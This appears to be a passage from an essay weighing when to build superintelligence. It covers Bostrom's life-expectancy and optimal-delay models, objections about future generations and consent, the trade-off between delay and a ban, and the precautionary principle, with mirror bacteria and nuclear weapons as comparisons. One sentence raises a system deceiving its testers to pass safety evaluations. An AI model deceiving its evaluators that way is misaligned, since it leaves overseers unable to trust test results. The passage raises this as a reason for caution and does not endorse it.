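In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it kills everybody at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

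(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

A second model allows for delay. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. The best policy is then to wait about nine years, until the risk is about 32%. One more year of research would lower it by about 1.6 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each of them would lose a 68% chance of the long life. This lowers the average person's chance by about 1.7 points, though the extra year that the others live offsets a little of the loss. Beyond this point, waiting loses more years of life than it saves.

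Bostrom then adds complications, such as people's preference for benefits that come soon, but the optimal delay usually remains a matter of years. It is longest when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes steady but slow progress. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have a system they can test directly. He summarizes the practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

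The model's largest omission is future generations, since it counts only people now alive. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the other perspective for later work. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that this work "might never get done" and that a full judgement would need other factors. Including future generations would reverse the answer for anyone who accepts his earlier estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Giving eight billion people an extra 1,360 years each would add about 10<sup>13</sup> years of life. If future people live a hundred years each, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 10<sup>16</sup> years, roughly a thousand times as much. That figure depends on the assumption that humanity would otherwise last, which Thorstad disputes.

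The model does not settle the question for people alive today either. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that people care about their descendants and humanity as well as their own years of life. He guesses, without citing a survey, that few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. His more important objection is that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

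Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. A ban would therefore also burden people who had not agreed to it. That is a good reason to ask them what they want, but it does little to justify a company deciding for them.

### Delay and renunciation

Quillette treats a ban as the loss of everything that AI would ever have achieved, whereas a delay loses only what people would have gained in the meantime. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of all deaths, postponing it for ten years would lead to about 62 million more deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million lives, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut that risk by 0.8 points. If superintelligence would prevent every death, the delay would have to cut the risk by nearly 8 points.

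Most of the prominent proposals would delay superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) points out that the 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition only "until" its conditions are met. The paper also cites a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence before it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Bostrom observes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, whose proposed treaty has no end date, seem to want superintelligence eventually.

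A delay may still become permanent. Bostrom compares the decision to entering cold water, which a swimmer can keep putting off for one more minute. The people in charge may also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades. He thinks the risk depends on who imposes the pause. If a leading company slows down by itself, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. That might take only a few months, which may be too little time to make the system safe. A worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, since no country would be left to continue the work, and enforcing it might lead towards a totalitarian world.

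A badly timed pause in AI training can also do harm. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, developers could make a sudden leap when it ends, and society would have had no practice with the systems in between. Waiting helps only if safety research continues and people have agreed in advance what evidence would end the pause. In a version of his model with safety tests, Bostrom replaces a fixed launch date with a rule to launch sooner if the tests keep going well and later if they do not.

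### Precaution and its critics

Another approach starts from scientific uncertainty rather than estimates of risk. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, governments agreed that when damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Lawyers call this the precautionary principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to AI and classifies extinction from AI as a threat whose existence scientists dispute. The paper concludes that the principle could in theory require regulation, while opponents of regulation cite the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

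The critic Fearon argues that superintelligence is too vague to fear, asking how anyone can define something that people cannot yet conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, few people could have imagined viruses, yet biological warfare became a real danger. This refutes Fearon's reason for dismissing the threat but gives no reason to think it likely, because most things that people cannot conceive of will never happen.

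The best-known critic of the principle is the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that strong versions of it forbid every course of action, because regulation carries risks of its own. In the model above, each option has a more than one-in-five chance of catastrophe over a century, so a rule against taking any such risk would exclude both. Applying the rule to the technology but not to the ban decides the question in advance.

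A weaker version of the precautionary principle avoids this problem but needs a threshold, a probability above which precautions become necessary. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out, in discussing whether AI systems can suffer, that nobody can apply the principle confidently without knowing which side of the threshold a system is on. The same is true of extinction, for which the illustrative estimates of Cappelen and colleagues run from 0.01% to 66%. The paper on AI consciousness adds that the principle only requires measures that cost relatively little. On that reading, it supports incident reporting, outside testing and spare vaccine capacity, all of which would help under either strategy. It cannot by itself justify or rule out a ban that might lead to millions of deaths.

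The principle can also settle who has to provide the evidence. Häggström thinks developers should show that a system's risk is small before they release it, and that their present tests cannot show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a system will meet, and a system able to deceive its testers could pass them all. A critic can reply that no developer could ever meet this standard, so it amounts to a ban. That objection is strong for a technology whose first failure people would survive, since they could release it carefully and learn, but much weaker where a failure could be final.

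### Two cases

The model favours elimination for mirror bacteria, which means never making them, even over a short horizon. This carries almost no one-time risk, because nobody has to give up a weapon or trust a rival who keeps one. The chance of success is good while few laboratories have the skill and the work would take a decade or more. The lost benefits are small, and a first failure might be impossible to correct. For now, enforcement means watching some laboratories and their suppliers, which concentrates little power. The result would become less certain if the skill spread, because the chance of success would fall and enforcement would have to reach many more people.

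Trying to abolish nuclear weapons immediately does badly on the same inputs. The one-time risk is substantial because a government that feared cheating might rearm or strike during the last stage of disarmament. The chance of success is low while the largest nuclear powers are not even negotiating cuts. Success would still leave a significant hazard if Schelling is right that disarmed rivals would race to rebuild their weapons in a crisis. Abolition would also remove whatever protection deterrence gives against conventional war. Living with the weapons is probably less dangerous over a few decades, although people in countries without them bear much of the risk and have no say in it.

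Over several centuries the ranking could reverse, because the yearly hazard of a standing arsenal adds up. A government that keeps its weapons for now can also change the inputs. Smaller arsenals and slower launch procedures would make keeping the weapons less dangerous, and better records of old plutonium would make abolition more likely to work. In the model, ten years of preparation similarly produced a better result than attempting elimination at once or never attempting it.
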